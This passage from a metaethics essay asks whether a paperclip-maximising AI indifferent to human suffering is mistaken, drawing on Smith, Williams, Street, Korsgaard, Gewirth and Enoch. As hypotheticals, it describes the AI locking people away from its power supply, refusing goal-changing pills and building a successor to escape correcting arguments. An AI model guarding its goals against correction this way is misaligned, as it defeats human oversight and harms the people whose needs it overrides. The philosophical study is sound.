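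Later results are mixed. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that pooled many studies and found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas miss the relevant deficit because they test abstract principles. In its study, psychopathic traits did affect how members of the public answered questions about causing others distress. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, published *do juvenile offenders have different morals*, which reports a wide range of unusual moral reasoning in young offenders with psychopathic traits. Adults don't show the same range, perhaps because they have matured or have become better at giving the expected answers.

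That last possibility matters for the maximiser, because anyone who can predict the expected answers will pass most of these tests. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate the two abilities by asking some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The study suggests that people with more psychopathic traits differ in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. The maximiser would get every question about society's standards right. An externalist would call this moral knowledge, but an internalist would not.

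The experiments also provide little direct evidence about whether the participants had any moral motives. A murderer may have felt some reluctance and overcome it. Refuting universalist moral internalism would require a clear case of somebody who knows what is right and has no motive at all to do it. Psychopaths may be such a case, but the experiments don't establish that they are.

The studies are even harder to apply to an alien mind, because psychopaths have human brains and learned about morality as children. A human child's emotional response to another person's pain may both teach her that hurting people is wrong and give her a motive not to do it. Damage to that response would then impair both her knowledge and her motives, as we would expect on Railton's view. But the maximiser could learn about right and wrong by studying what people say and do, without any such response. If some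 human beings know what is right but have no motive to do it, a machine presumably could too. If no human beings are like this, the reason may be how humans learn, and the maximiser might still know that the hospital is right and make 100 million paperclips instead.

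## Would full information and coherent reasoning bring every agent to the same values?

Suppose the maximiser learned every relevant fact, pictured every outcome vividly and removed every inconsistency from its goals. If it would then want the iron to become a hospital, its present wish for paperclips would be a mistake much like Fred's wish for the box without the diamond. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that moral truth depends on every possible agent coming to share the same desires under these conditions.

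### What all fully rational agents would want

Smith wanted to reconcile three claims that look inconsistent: moral judgements are about objective matters, they have some necessary connection with motivation, and (as Hume thought) beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. If judging an act right is believing an objective fact, it is hard to see why a desire should come with that belief. Smith's solution was to treat the moral fact as a fact about desires. On his account, an act is right in given circumstances if all fully rational agents would want it done in those circumstances. Someone who believes she would want to keep her promise if she were fully rational, but has no desire to keep it, is therefore incoherent. A coherent person who judges an act right will have some desire to do it.

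A fully rational agent, in Smith's sense, has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. She deliberates well, without interference from conditions such as depression, and her desires are as coherent and unified as possible. Smith treats this ideal self as an adviser to the real one. For example, suppose Ann tends to start shouting during quarrels. Her ideal self would stay calm and have no need to walk out, but would want the real Ann to leave before she starts shouting.

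Smith explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that "all" covers every possible agent. If every actual agent happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and the moral facts would have been different if they had wanted something else. Smith meant to rule out that kind of relativism, so he can't exclude the maximiser.

If every fully rational agent would want the hospital, building it is right, and the maximiser would want it too if it reasoned well enough. If they would all want paperclips, everyone has a reason to make paperclips. Smith wouldn't call this a moral reason, because he held that moral desirability is about people's flourishing or treating them with equal concern and respect. But if even one possible maximiser would still want paperclips after reasoning perfectly, while all the other agents wanted the hospital, neither use of the iron is right.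 The same applies to any other question on which such an agent would still disagree with the rest, including whether torture is wrong.

*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* calls this a unanimity requirement and argues that Smith has no adequate answer to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal. Some readers of Smith's book concluded that his analysis, combined with a lack of convergence, leads to error theory, the view that moral claims are attempts to state truths but none of them are true.

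One could avoid this result by rejecting the analysis. Lenman argues in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that people's moral commitments don't presuppose that all rational agents must converge on them, and can survive even if their justification works only for people who already hold them. This seems true of ordinary moral life. A nurse who relieves a patient's pain doesn't assume that a Dalek, one of the murderous aliens in *Doctor Who*, would approve after more reflection. But such a justification gives the Dalek no reason to relieve pain, and Smith wanted morality to give every rational agent a reason.

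### Tastes, ideals and the historical record

Agreement is easy to find if it is described vaguely enough. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, observes that two people who both want to listen to music agree less than two who both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud. The humane agent and the maximiser already agree that the iron should be made into something, but Smith needs them to agree on what to make.

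Smith argues that people with different tastes can still agree about what to do in each set of circumstances, if a person's preferences count among her circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, and even full information might not change that. But he can agree that if he preferred wine, a good local wine bar would give him a reason to go there, and a wine drinker can say the same about beer.

Sobel thinks this is a good answer for tastes, but he points out that people also have ideals, a distinction he borrows from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be. Smith's full convergence would require rational agents to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and then share all their ideals, including personal ones that nobody thinks morality requires, such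 as a commitment to dressing well.

The maximiser would refuse a pill that made it love hospitals, because it wants there to be paperclips whatever it may come to want later. The humane agent likewise wants patients to recover even if it stops caring about them. Each holds its goal as an ideal in Gibbard's sense, not as a taste. Smith's treatment of beer and wine can't reconcile them, because it works only for tastes, where each side can accept that anyone with a given taste should indulge it.

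Sobel also finds it hard to believe that there would be no reasons at all without convergence. He prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and he thinks that preference is enough to give him a reason to choose it. On Smith's view, he would lose even his reason to avoid pain if rational agents failed to converge. Smith had argued that agents who failed to converge would have no common subject when they talked about reasons. Sobel replies that they can still discuss Ann's reasons, since there is a fact about what Ann would want if she deliberated well. The humane agent and the maximiser could discuss each other's reasons in the same way, though they might have nothing to dispute, since they could agree that the maximiser has a reason to make paperclips and the humane agent has a reason to build the hospital.

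Smith's main evidence for convergence was historical. He said that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that disputes that once looked entrenched have ended. This evidence matters to any realist who expects convergence because, as *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* explains, such a realist has to hold that argument between reasonable parties could in principle settle most moral disagreements. Sobel replies that agreement has often had other causes. People agreed because they were mistaken about the facts, deferred to religious authority, or had been brought up with the same moral vocabulary, or because those who would have objected were in no position to do so. Smith needs cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Sobel adds that agreement among all living humans would not be enough, since people could then make themselves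 right by killing dissenters.

Derek Parfit was more cautious than Smith. He wrote that ethics without religion is at a very early stage, and that nobody can yet predict whether people will come to agree about it as they have about mathematics. If most past moral argument relied on religion, it is poor evidence about what reasoning without religion would achieve, and even weaker evidence about a mind that starts with no sympathy for anyone.

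Smith now calls his 1994 attempt to establish convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each test general principles against particular judgements, adjust both until they fit, and carefully consider the other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, someone who thinks, roughly, that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. To show that ideal reasoners converge, Smith has to say which of the two, if either, is an ideal reasoner. He can't pick the one whose premises lead to moral truth, because on his theory there is no moral truth unless ideal reasoners converge. In 1994 he proposed excluding people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now thinks he never showed how to identify these faults without already knowing who was right. If this problem arises for two philosophers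 who share so much, it will also arise for the maximiser.

### A deliberative route from paperclips

Bernard Williams thought that an agent's reasons depend on what already motivates it. In *Internal and external reasons*, he refines the simple idea that a person has a reason to do something if it would satisfy one of her desires. On his account, she has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her existing motivations, which include her loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional response as well as her desires. As she deliberates, she may correct her beliefs, gain new motivations by using her imagination, or work out what her goal amounts to, as people do when they want an entertaining evening and have to decide what would count as one.

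Full information and coherent reasoning could change the maximiser's choices a great deal. Suppose it falsely believes that the miners who supply its ore are healthy. In fact, many have a disease that a hospital could treat, and if they stayed at work they would dig enough ore for another 300 million paperclips. Once the maximiser learns this, it has a reason to build the hospital, because it would give up 100 million paperclips to gain 300 million. That reason disappears if machines can dig the ore using fewer resources.

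A woman with no interest in giving to a hospital may want to give once she imagines a ward full of patients. Smith treats this as a matter of coherence: if imagining an outcome pleases you, you should be disposed to bring it about. The maximiser can model the ward in full detail, but this requirement won't change what it wants unless what it models pleases or distresses it. Perhaps no mind can imagine agony accurately without feeling something like it. That would give the maximiser a motive to stop imagining, but wouldn't by itself make it care about the patients. If it did come to care about people's pain, that would be because its designers had built it to respond as humans do, and paperclips would no longer be its only final goal.

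The demand for consistency can change human values more than the maximiser's, because humans have many values to reconcile. A man who minds his own headaches and his children's, but not a stranger's, may find it hard to explain the difference. Smith thinks that desires are open to criticism if they aren't suitably general or don't form a unified set. The maximiser's desires are about as unified as desires can be. If asked why it prefers paperclips to staples, it might conceivably adopt a more general goal, such as making things that hold paper together, but it would still use up the iron just as quickly.

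It is also unclear why consistency should bind anyone. Carlsmith discusses three claims that seem plausible but can't all be true: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it is permissible to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child, and the two cases don't differ in any morally significant way. A realist will say that one of the claims is false. Someone who thinks there is no independent moral truth might ignore the inconsistency and buy the suit. Carlsmith doesn't think it is enough to say that some people happen to like consistency, since ethicists treat it as a fixed constraint and don't weigh it against their other values.

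He is also not fully satisfied by the usual appeal to "money pumps", in which an agent with circular preferences pays for a series of trades and ends up where it began. But the maximiser would take money pumps seriously. If it preferred one wire mill to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, and gave up a kilogram of wire for each switch, it would lose enough wire for 3,000 paperclips each time it completed the cycle. It therefore has a good reason to be consistent, and consistency makes it better at turning iron into paperclips.

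Finally, the maximiser can find better means of making paperclips. It might waste less wire, or sell the iron at a high price and buy twice as much elsewhere.

All of this may change what the maximiser does, and in the case of the miners it leads the maximiser to build a hospital. But none of it makes the maximiser want patients to recover for their own sake. On Williams's view, then, once the miners are gone, it has no reason to build the hospital. This conclusion about reasons is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that building the hospital is right whatever the maximiser has reason to do. It counts against moral truth only when combined with Smith's claim that whatever is right must give every agent a reason.

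Smith could reply that Williams's picture of deliberation is too narrow. For Smith, deliberating includes trying to justify one's desires systematically, and this can create new final desires and destroy old ones. People do change in this way. Someone may begin by caring only about her own success and, when challenged to say why it matters more than anybody else's, find that she can't. But the challenge moves her because she was prepared to treat other people's success as the same kind of thing as her own. Smith would need to show what could make such a challenge move a mind that cares about nothing except paperclips.

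### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Sharon Street accepts something close to Williams's conclusion about reasons in general. According to *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, her theory is that whether something is a reason for an agent depends on that agent's own normative point of view. The standard test case is Gibbard's perfectly coherent Caligula. Street's theory seems to imply that if he has made no factual mistake, he has a reason to torture people, and that the maximiser likewise has a reason to make paperclips. In a passage quoted in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*, Street also writes that when two communities use "good" differently, there is "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" to decide between them.

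Parfit thought that some aims are irrational in themselves, no matter how coherent the person who has them is. His example was a man who would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday. Street replied in an essay called *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, where she tries to fill in the details of such a life until the man no longer seems irrational.

Richard Chappell describes two of Street's versions of the man in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he desperately wants to cancel the operation he arranged on Monday. He is then almost two people in conflict, and it may be morally objectionable for one to inflict pain on the other. In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he has it. He feels as detached from it as a Buddhist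 monk on hot coals, so he doesn't really suffer. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him.

Chappell thinks neither man is the one Parfit had in mind. Indy's pain feels different on Tuesdays, so his preference might be a reasonable response to that difference rather than to the day. To remove this complication, Chappell offers the man a choice. A machine can make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, after brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday, or moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he will suffer as badly as anyone would, and he will have chosen this because of the day's name. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays looks as irrational as ever.

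This is a good objection to the story about Indy. The verdict still rests on an intuition that Street could reject, but the intuition is hard to give up. The objection applies much less clearly to the maximiser. The pain that Chappell's man chooses will feel as agonising as pain on any other day, when he would try to avoid it. He is making an arbitrary exception to something he already cares about. The maximiser makes no such exception, because it doesn't care about the patients' suffering at all.

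Parfit also thought that if an act will cause someone agony, this counts against doing it, regardless of anyone's attitudes. He said that if there were no truths of this kind, nothing would matter. Street thinks that things can matter to people without mattering in Parfit's sense. If Parfit is right, the maximiser ignores a genuine reason when it leaves the patients to suffer. But then full information and coherence would not be enough to correct it, unless "full information" includes the fact that suffering counts against an act and coherence requires agents to act on that fact. As Sobel says, one can always guarantee convergence by counting people as having deliberated properly only if they reach the approved conclusions. A guarantee obtained that way is no evidence that reasoning leads to those conclusions.

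### What is lost if the maximiser makes no mistake

Joe Carlsmith asks what would be missing if Street and Williams were right. He imagines that a human who wants to build a utopia and a paperclip maximiser both reach an empty planet and refuse to share it. On views he groups as "subjectivist", each side acts on the values it would keep after ideal reflection, and nothing independent of those values favours either side. Seen from outside, their war is no different from one between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser.

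Carlsmith thinks that such views may fail to capture the authority of morality. In his example, some bored men are beating a homeless man for fun, and a passer-by tells them to stop. She is giving an order that she thinks they are bound to obey regardless of what they want, rather than informing them that she dislikes what they are doing or that they would dislike it if they understood it better. If each side is only trying to get the world it prefers, it is hard to see what could entitle her to give that order.

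Carlsmith shows that the problem would remain even if the men were making a mistake. Bob, who refuses treatment for his cancer, may be making a terrible mistake by his own standards, and other people can tell him so, but this doesn't entitle them to order him into hospital. Even if there were an objectively correct ranking of outcomes, say by how much pleasure they contain, we would need a further argument to show that anyone who ignored it was subject to other people's commands. Likewise, even if Smith's theory held and values converged, the humane agent could tell the maximiser that it would want the hospital if it reasoned better, but this would not by itself give the humane agent authority over the iron.

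Carlsmith suggests that authority might come partly from norms that very different agents have reason to uphold, though he admits that this doesn't fully capture his reaction to the beating. If no argument can show that the maximiser is mistaken, the humane agent can still try to save the patients, and it can still truly say that letting them die is wrong, in its own sense of "wrong". But it can no longer say that the maximiser has failed to recognise an authority that binds them both.

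### Does logic have the same problem?

Even if a perfectly intelligent mind could hear every moral argument and remain unmoved, that doesn't by itself show that morality is subjective, because no argument in logic would persuade every possible mind either. In a story Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts a set of premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept, as a further premise, that if those premises are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion, and Achilles can go on adding premises forever without persuading it.

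Something similar is true of induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Imagine a mind that expects the opposite. Its furnace has melted iron 1,000 times, so it is confident that the furnace will fail next time. If you tell it that this way of thinking has always been wrong before, it will expect to be right next time. Any argument from its record relies on induction, which it rejects. The furnace will still melt the iron, and nobody concludes from this mind's disagreement that whether iron melts is a matter of opinion.

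The comparison shows that there can be facts that some minds could never be argued into accepting. Moral realists can therefore answer the charge that the maximiser's indifference refutes them. The comparison also supports Chappell's appeal to what fully reasonable agents would accept, rather than what every agent would accept. It helps Smith's 1994 theory less, because Smith can exclude the mind that rejects induction as not fully rational, but to exclude the maximiser he has to find a fault in its reasoning.

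A maximiser that rejected induction would defeat its own aim, because it would never light the furnace and would finish with no paperclips. But a maximiser that is indifferent to morality finishes with about 100 million, and ignoring the patients helps it do so.

A realist can answer that a belief is mistaken if it is false, whether or not the error frustrates the believer's aims. Suppose a mind with no projects, and no interest in whether its predictions come true, predicts that a furnace will fail. If the furnace keeps working, the mind was still wrong. Perhaps desires are subject to a standard as well. Smith mentions a suggestion by Judith Jarvis Thomson that a desire is correct if what you desire is desirable, just as a belief is correct if what you believe is true. If paperclips aren't desirable, the maximiser's desire for them would then be incorrect even if it were fully satisfied.

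This is coherent, but it assumes there are facts about what is desirable that don't depend on what anyone wants. Both sides can watch what happens to the iron in the furnace, but nothing they see will show whether the hospital was more desirable than the paperclips, at least to an agent that doesn't already think patients matter. The comparison with logic and induction removes one objection to such facts, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

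Street can accept the comparison and draw the opposite lesson. She thinks reasons for belief also depend on the thinker's point of view, so for her, morality is no worse off than science. But *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that this view of belief is inconsistent with another of her claims, that her theory of practical reasons is true from every possible point of view.

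To close the gap between the two minds' values, a defender of morality would have to find an aim that the maximiser has simply because it is an agent, and show that ignoring the patients defeats that aim. Smith no longer expects moral argument alone to make everyone's desires converge, and he now looks for an answer in the nature of agency.

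## Does acting for reasons commit an agent to morality?

Constitutivists think that acting has requirements built into it, just as playing chess requires trying to checkmate your opponent. They think that moral or rational requirements follow from these. They look for something that every agent must accept in order to act, and try to show that accepting it commits the agent to morality. If they succeed, the maximiser is already committed to morality, because it acts to make paperclips.

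Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, says the constitutivist strategy works only if the requirements can be derived from the nature of agency and agency isn't optional in the way playing chess is. Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith each attempt the derivation. David Enoch argues that even if it succeeded, the requirements would bind only those who had some reason to be agents.

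### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

Gewirth published his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets it out as a series of claims that each agent must accept from its own point of view. In outline:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I can't achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
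3. Other agents therefore ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
4. In holding this, I claim a right to freedom and well-being.
5. I claim the right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that all agents have it.

"Good" in step 1 means only "worth achieving", and a burglar regards his burglaries as good in this sense. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and whatever maintains or extends an agent's abilities, such as education. The right in step 4 is "prudential" because the agent bases it on its own needs, and it becomes moral only in step 5. Gewirth thought that respecting this right requires helping others if they can't secure freedom and well-being themselves and the helper can do so without a comparable loss. The patients lack health. If the maximiser gave up the iron, it would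 lose paperclips but keep its own freedom and well-being, so presumably it should give it up.

Gewirth claimed only that every agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, or else contradict itself. According to Beyleveld, an agent that thinks it may violate this principle contradicts the claim that it is an agent. It is still an agent, just as someone who says "I am not speaking" is still speaking. If the argument works, the maximiser is an agent, but it is mistaken.

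The argument doesn't apply to the wired maximiser described earlier, because that machine doesn't regard anything as worth achieving. A maximiser that does value paperclips can accept step 1 and, for now, step 2, since it needs electricity and working parts. But it wants these things only as long as they lead to more paperclips. If a machine that was better at making paperclips became available, the maximiser would let it take over and have itself melted down for wire.

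Step 3 is the first step that the paperclip maximiser can clearly reject. It wants people to stay away from its power supply and will lock the gates to keep them out, but it doesn't have to think that they *ought* to stay away. Similarly, a chess player who must protect her queen doesn't conclude that her opponent ought not to attack it.

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defended the step from "I must have freedom and well-being" to "others ought to leave them alone" by trying to derive a contradiction from denying it. An agent who denies that others ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone must accept that they may take them away, and therefore that she may lack them. This contradicts her claim that she must have them. Martin Golding objected that an amoralist could refuse to assert or deny anything about rights. Gewirth agreed that this would be conclusive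 if an agent could do without "ought" and similar concepts altogether, but he thought no agent could. If only one course of action will save the amoralist's life, she will accept that she ought to take it. Gewirth inferred that she must also think that she ought to be free to take it and that others ought not to stop her.

The maximiser can accept that it ought to guard its power supply, in the sense that doing so will lead to more paperclips. It can say in the same sense that others "ought" not to stop it, because there will be fewer paperclips if they do. This is true, but it doesn't imply that anyone else has a reason not to interfere. Gewirth insisted that "must" and "may" in his argument both refer to what the agent itself requires. If so, the demand on other people also describes only what the agent requires. If the demand means more than that, the maximiser can reject it without contradicting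 itself.

Even if the maximiser claimed a right, it could resist step 5. A handout from Pomona College (2021) considers someone who claims rights only because he is, for example, an American or a male. He seems committed to saying that he would have no right to freedom if he were not one, although he would need it just as much. The maximiser could claim its right only as a maker of paperclips and accept that it would have no such right if it stopped wanting them, since dismantling it would then serve its present goal. Per Bauhn argues in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) that prudence, as Gewirth understood it, requires agents to identify with the role of an agent in general, not just with their particular purposes. But an agent with only one final goal seems to have no motive to identify with that role.

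### Korsgaard and the publicity of reasons

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard begins with the human ability to step back from a desire. An animal that wants food goes after it, but a person can notice that she wants something and ask whether this gives her a reason to act. While she is reflecting, she can't act without an answer. Korsgaard holds that a desire gives a person a reason if she can endorse acting on it after reflection.

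Ann needs a principle to decide what to endorse, and the principle she adopts depends on how she thinks of herself. She may see herself as a nurse, a mother or a citizen. Korsgaard calls such a description a practical identity if Ann values herself and finds her life worth living under it. Korsgaard admits that having a practical identity is not enough to commit an agent to morality, because an egoist has one too. The maximiser might have one as a maker of paperclips.

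Korsgaard then asks why it matters whether Ann lives up to any of these identities. She answers that Ann needs some practical identity because she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons. To treat anything as a reason, Korsgaard concludes, Ann must value her own humanity, the reflective nature that is the source of her reasons. Korsgaard compares this to Kant's argument that people take things to be important because those things are important to them, so they must take themselves to be important.

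The maximiser can say paperclips are important and that it matters itself only as a means of making them. It doesn't think its wanting paperclips is what makes them matter, since it would refuse a pill that made it stop wanting them. Korsgaard would deny that paperclips have any value apart from someone's valuing them. But even if the maximiser's choices did make paperclips valuable, it wouldn't follow that the maximiser was valuable, just as a queen's signature can turn a bill into a law without being a law itself.

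Korsgaard agrees with critics of Gewirth that consistency alone would not take Ann from valuing her own humanity to valuing Ben's. It would require her to grant that Ben's desires give *him* reasons, as hers do for her, but the two could still be permanently at odds. Korsgaard therefore argues that reasons can't be private. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to communicate. If Ann were the only possible judge of whether she had used a word correctly, whatever seemed correct to her would be correct. Korsgaard thinks reasons resemble meanings in this respect. Both involve one party laying down a rule that another can follow or break, and if Ann can bind herself in this way, she must be able to bind others too.

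According to Korsgaard, if someone calls Ann's name, he gives her a reason to stop. She may have a better reason to hurry, but if she walks on, she will be ignoring him. Similarly, if Ben is tormenting a stranger, the stranger can ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. Ben realises that he would resent it and would think his tormentor was obliged to stop. He would think this just because he is a person, so he has to admit that the stranger, who is also a person, can place him under the same obligation.

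Wittgenstein's argument suggests at most that others must be able to understand the maximiser's reasons. The humane agent can, since it knows exactly why the maximiser wants the iron. But understanding a reason doesn't mean sharing it. An officer who decodes an enemy order to fire understands the words and knows that somebody wrote them, yet he gains no reason to fire. The maximiser could listen to a patient's plea for treatment in the same way. It might also have no answer when asked how it would like to be treated as it treats the patients. If somebody melted down its paperclips, it would try to stop them, but it needn't feel resentment or think that they had wronged it.

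Korsgaard concedes that her argument would fail for someone who didn't see himself as one person among others. She thinks no one is really like this, because anyone who hears speech as words rather than noise already acknowledges that the speaker is someone. But the maximiser could acknowledge that the speaker is someone without treating the speaker's needs as a reason to act.

Korsgaard also suggests a sense in which the maximiser might share our notion of "right". She thinks that "right" names the problem of what to do, and that different moral views are proposed solutions. Alien scientists would share this concept, she says, because they too would have asked what they ought to believe. A maximiser that reflected on what to do would presumably share it as well. But she adds that the aliens' problems might take a different form, and so call for different solutions. In that case the hospital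 could be the solution to the humane agent's problem and paperclips the solution to the maximiser's, with neither agent mistaken.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel asks why a reflective self has to decide anything at all. Korsgaard thinks reflection forces people to ask whether their goals give them reasons. The wired maximiser doesn't face that question, even if it has an accurate model of its own goal and uses it to predict what it will do. On her account, such a machine doesn't act for reasons. If the rest of her argument worked, a reflective maximiser would be a mistaken agent, but the wired one wouldn't be an agent in the relevant sense.

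### Smith's ideal agents

Smith gave up on showing that rational agents would converge through moral argument alone, and *The Ethics of Agency* (2025) starts instead from the abilities that make something an agent. An agent can find out what the world is like and act to realise its desires. An ideal agent has both abilities to the greatest possible degree, and has them "robustly", meaning that it would keep and use them even if circumstances were somewhat different. Any agent has reason to do exactly what its ideal counterpart would want it to do in its circumstances. At first sight, the maximiser is close to ideal, because it knows a great deal and is very good at getting what it wants.

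Smith argues that an ideal agent can't have just any desires. What an agent can do this afternoon depends on what it did this morning, when it might have wanted to deceive its later self or might not have bothered to keep up its skills. If it avoided both only because of the desires it happened to have, its abilities this afternoon are fragile. Smith infers that an ideal agent, simply by being ideal, must want to have the abilities of an agent and must want not to interfere with its own use of them.

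He then extends the argument to other people, who could also deceive Ann or frustrate her plans, and whose help she needed to develop her abilities. Her abilities would be fragile if these people were kind only by chance. An ideal agent must therefore live among other ideal agents. They must all want every agent to have abilities to use, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them, unless that use would itself be interference.

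On this view, every agent has a reason to help others gain and keep their abilities, a reason not to interfere, and a reason to do whatever it wants. Smith counts the first two as moral because they don't depend on the agent's particular desires. They also protect infants and many animals. The maximiser therefore has a moral reason to help the patients and a non-moral reason to make paperclips. The best option is the one closest to how agents would combine helping, not interfering and pursuing their own aims if all agents were ideal, though Smith gives no formula for weighing these reasons. Using the iron for the hospital would presumably be better. If Smith is right, the maximiser is in error because it ignores reasons that it has.

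The difficulty is that *other people's* desires to help Ann protect her, while her own desire to help protects them. A town is safest when its neighbours are peaceful, but it doesn't follow that its own peacefulness protects it, except perhaps strategically, by encouraging the neighbours to stay peaceful. The maximiser could surround itself with machines that wanted only to help it, and protect them in return because they were useful. Smith could answer that this arrangement is fragile because it works only while the maximiser still wants paperclips. But the maximiser guards that desire carefully, and it is hard to see why caring about the patients for their own sake would make it better at learning or getting what it wants.

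### Agents and shmagents

Enoch (2006) argued in *Agency, shmagency* that even if one of these derivations succeeded, it wouldn't establish an authority that nobody could reject. He imagined a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks the feature from which the constitutivist derives the requirements. In Korsgaard's later work, that feature is the aim of constituting oneself, which roughly means making oneself into a unified agent. In a passage that Ferrero quotes, the shmagent grants that it can't act without this aim, asks why it should act, and says, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent".

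Enoch compared agency with chess. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, illustrates the comparison with a player in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing her rook may be the correct chess move, but she should leave. She has a reason to make the correct move only if she has a reason to keep playing. Similarly, Enoch argued that the requirements of agency matter to someone only if she has a reason to be an agent, and that constitutivism can't supply that reason.

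Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess. All other activities fall within agency, since playing chess and giving it up are both things that agents do. And a person can consider whether to play chess without playing it, but she can't consider whether to be an agent without being one, because weighing reasons is an exercise of agency. A shmagent that seriously asks for a reason is therefore already an agent. J. David Velleman similarly argues that a being without the aim that defines agency isn't engaged in practical reasoning, and so can't demand reasons for acting.

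Silverstein thinks people can escape agency, since they do so every time they fall asleep. He distinguishes two versions of Enoch's question. In the first, an agent asks whether to go on being an agent, as a soldier does when he considers throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades. This question makes sense, but the requirements of agency settle it, even when the answer is to stop being an agent. The second version asks what a non-agent has reason to do, and Silverstein thinks it makes no sense. Squirrels, for example, don't act for reasons, so there are no reasons for them to do one thing rather than another.

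In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch responds by comparing his challenge with sceptical challenges about knowledge. He denies that the sceptic has to be a real opponent with a position to defend. Suppose a philosopher writes a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts the intellect. She may be inconsistent, but other people who write papers still have to answer her argument. Likewise, agents can ask whether the requirements of agency have any authority, even if no shmagent could. According to Silverstein, Enoch also allows that constitutivists might answer this doubt by claiming that to be a reason just is to be suitably connected to the aim of agency, much as to be water is to be H2O.

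Philosophers still disagree about whether the shmagency objection succeeds. In *Rationality, Shmationality*, Leffler (2019) agrees that becoming a shmagent would be self-defeating for an agent, but says the usual reply overlooks shmagents who are already outside agency and considering whether to become agents. Hille Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This limited claim seems right, since a requirement might apply to Ann just because she is an agent, even if she has no further reason to be one.

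But the reply to Enoch doesn't show that the requirements of agency are moral. Velleman thinks action aims at intelligibility, or doing what makes sense, and making paperclips makes sense for an agent that wants nothing else. Ferrero defends only the general strategy and leaves open whether anyone can derive substantive requirements from agency. So even if Enoch is wrong, the maximiser can still refuse Gewirth's third step and resist Korsgaard's and Smith's arguments at the points already described.

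### If the maximiser is not an agent

Silverstein doubts that anything without the defining feature of agency would be much like an agent. At best, he says, it would resemble what Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that follows its desires as an animal does. But the wired maximiser can design alloys, negotiate with mining companies and plan centuries ahead. Silverstein could answer that it resembles an agent only in what it gets done. That answer may be enough to deny that the maximiser has reasons, but what it gets done is what matters to the patients.

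If the wired maximiser isn't an agent in the relevant sense, it violates no requirement by turning the iron into wire, and it is no more mistaken about what is right than a flood that washed the iron away. There is then no disagreement to resolve, but the humane agent still doesn't get the iron. It might be easier to decide whether to switch the machine off, though, because Gewirth's principle gives rights to agents, and a machine that wasn't one would have no right under that principle for the humane agent to violate.

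If the maximiser is an agent in error, an argument could expose its mistake, but it might have little interest in correcting it. Circular preferences would make it waste wire, whereas a contradiction in its beliefs about rights need not hinder its goal at all. If it expected the argument to change its behaviour, it could build a wired machine with the same goal, give that machine the iron and switch itself off. A constitutivist would say that it acted wrongly, since it was still an agent when it made the choice. Similarly, a man who arranges for a hypnotist to make him rob a bank has done wrong before he goes into the trance. But once the maximiser had switched itself off, only the wired machine would be left, and no argument about the requirements of agency would apply to it.

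## Could they settle who gets the atoms without agreeing on what is right?

Two agents can stop fighting over a pile of iron without either changing its mind about what is right. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky gives the example of three people who find a pie, one of them a psychopath who demands all of it. The other two might use politics or game theory to end the quarrel peacefully, but Yudkowsky says this would not make the three agree about values. Suppose they settle the quarrel by giving him half the pie. Nobody gets hurt, but the two still think a third each was fair, and he still wants the rest.

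Yudkowsky (2008) had already written a dialogue about such a pie, *The Bedrock of Fairness*. Yancy wants equal shares, Zaire wants half for himself, and Xannon hopes to average everyone's idea of a fair division. But averaging rewards greed: if the others propose equal thirds, Zaire gets about 39% of the pie by claiming half and about 56% by claiming all of it. One commenter pointed out that if Xannon and Yancy also claim half each, the average goes back to a third each. Zaire would still be no more convinced that equal shares are fair.

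### Bargaining over the iron

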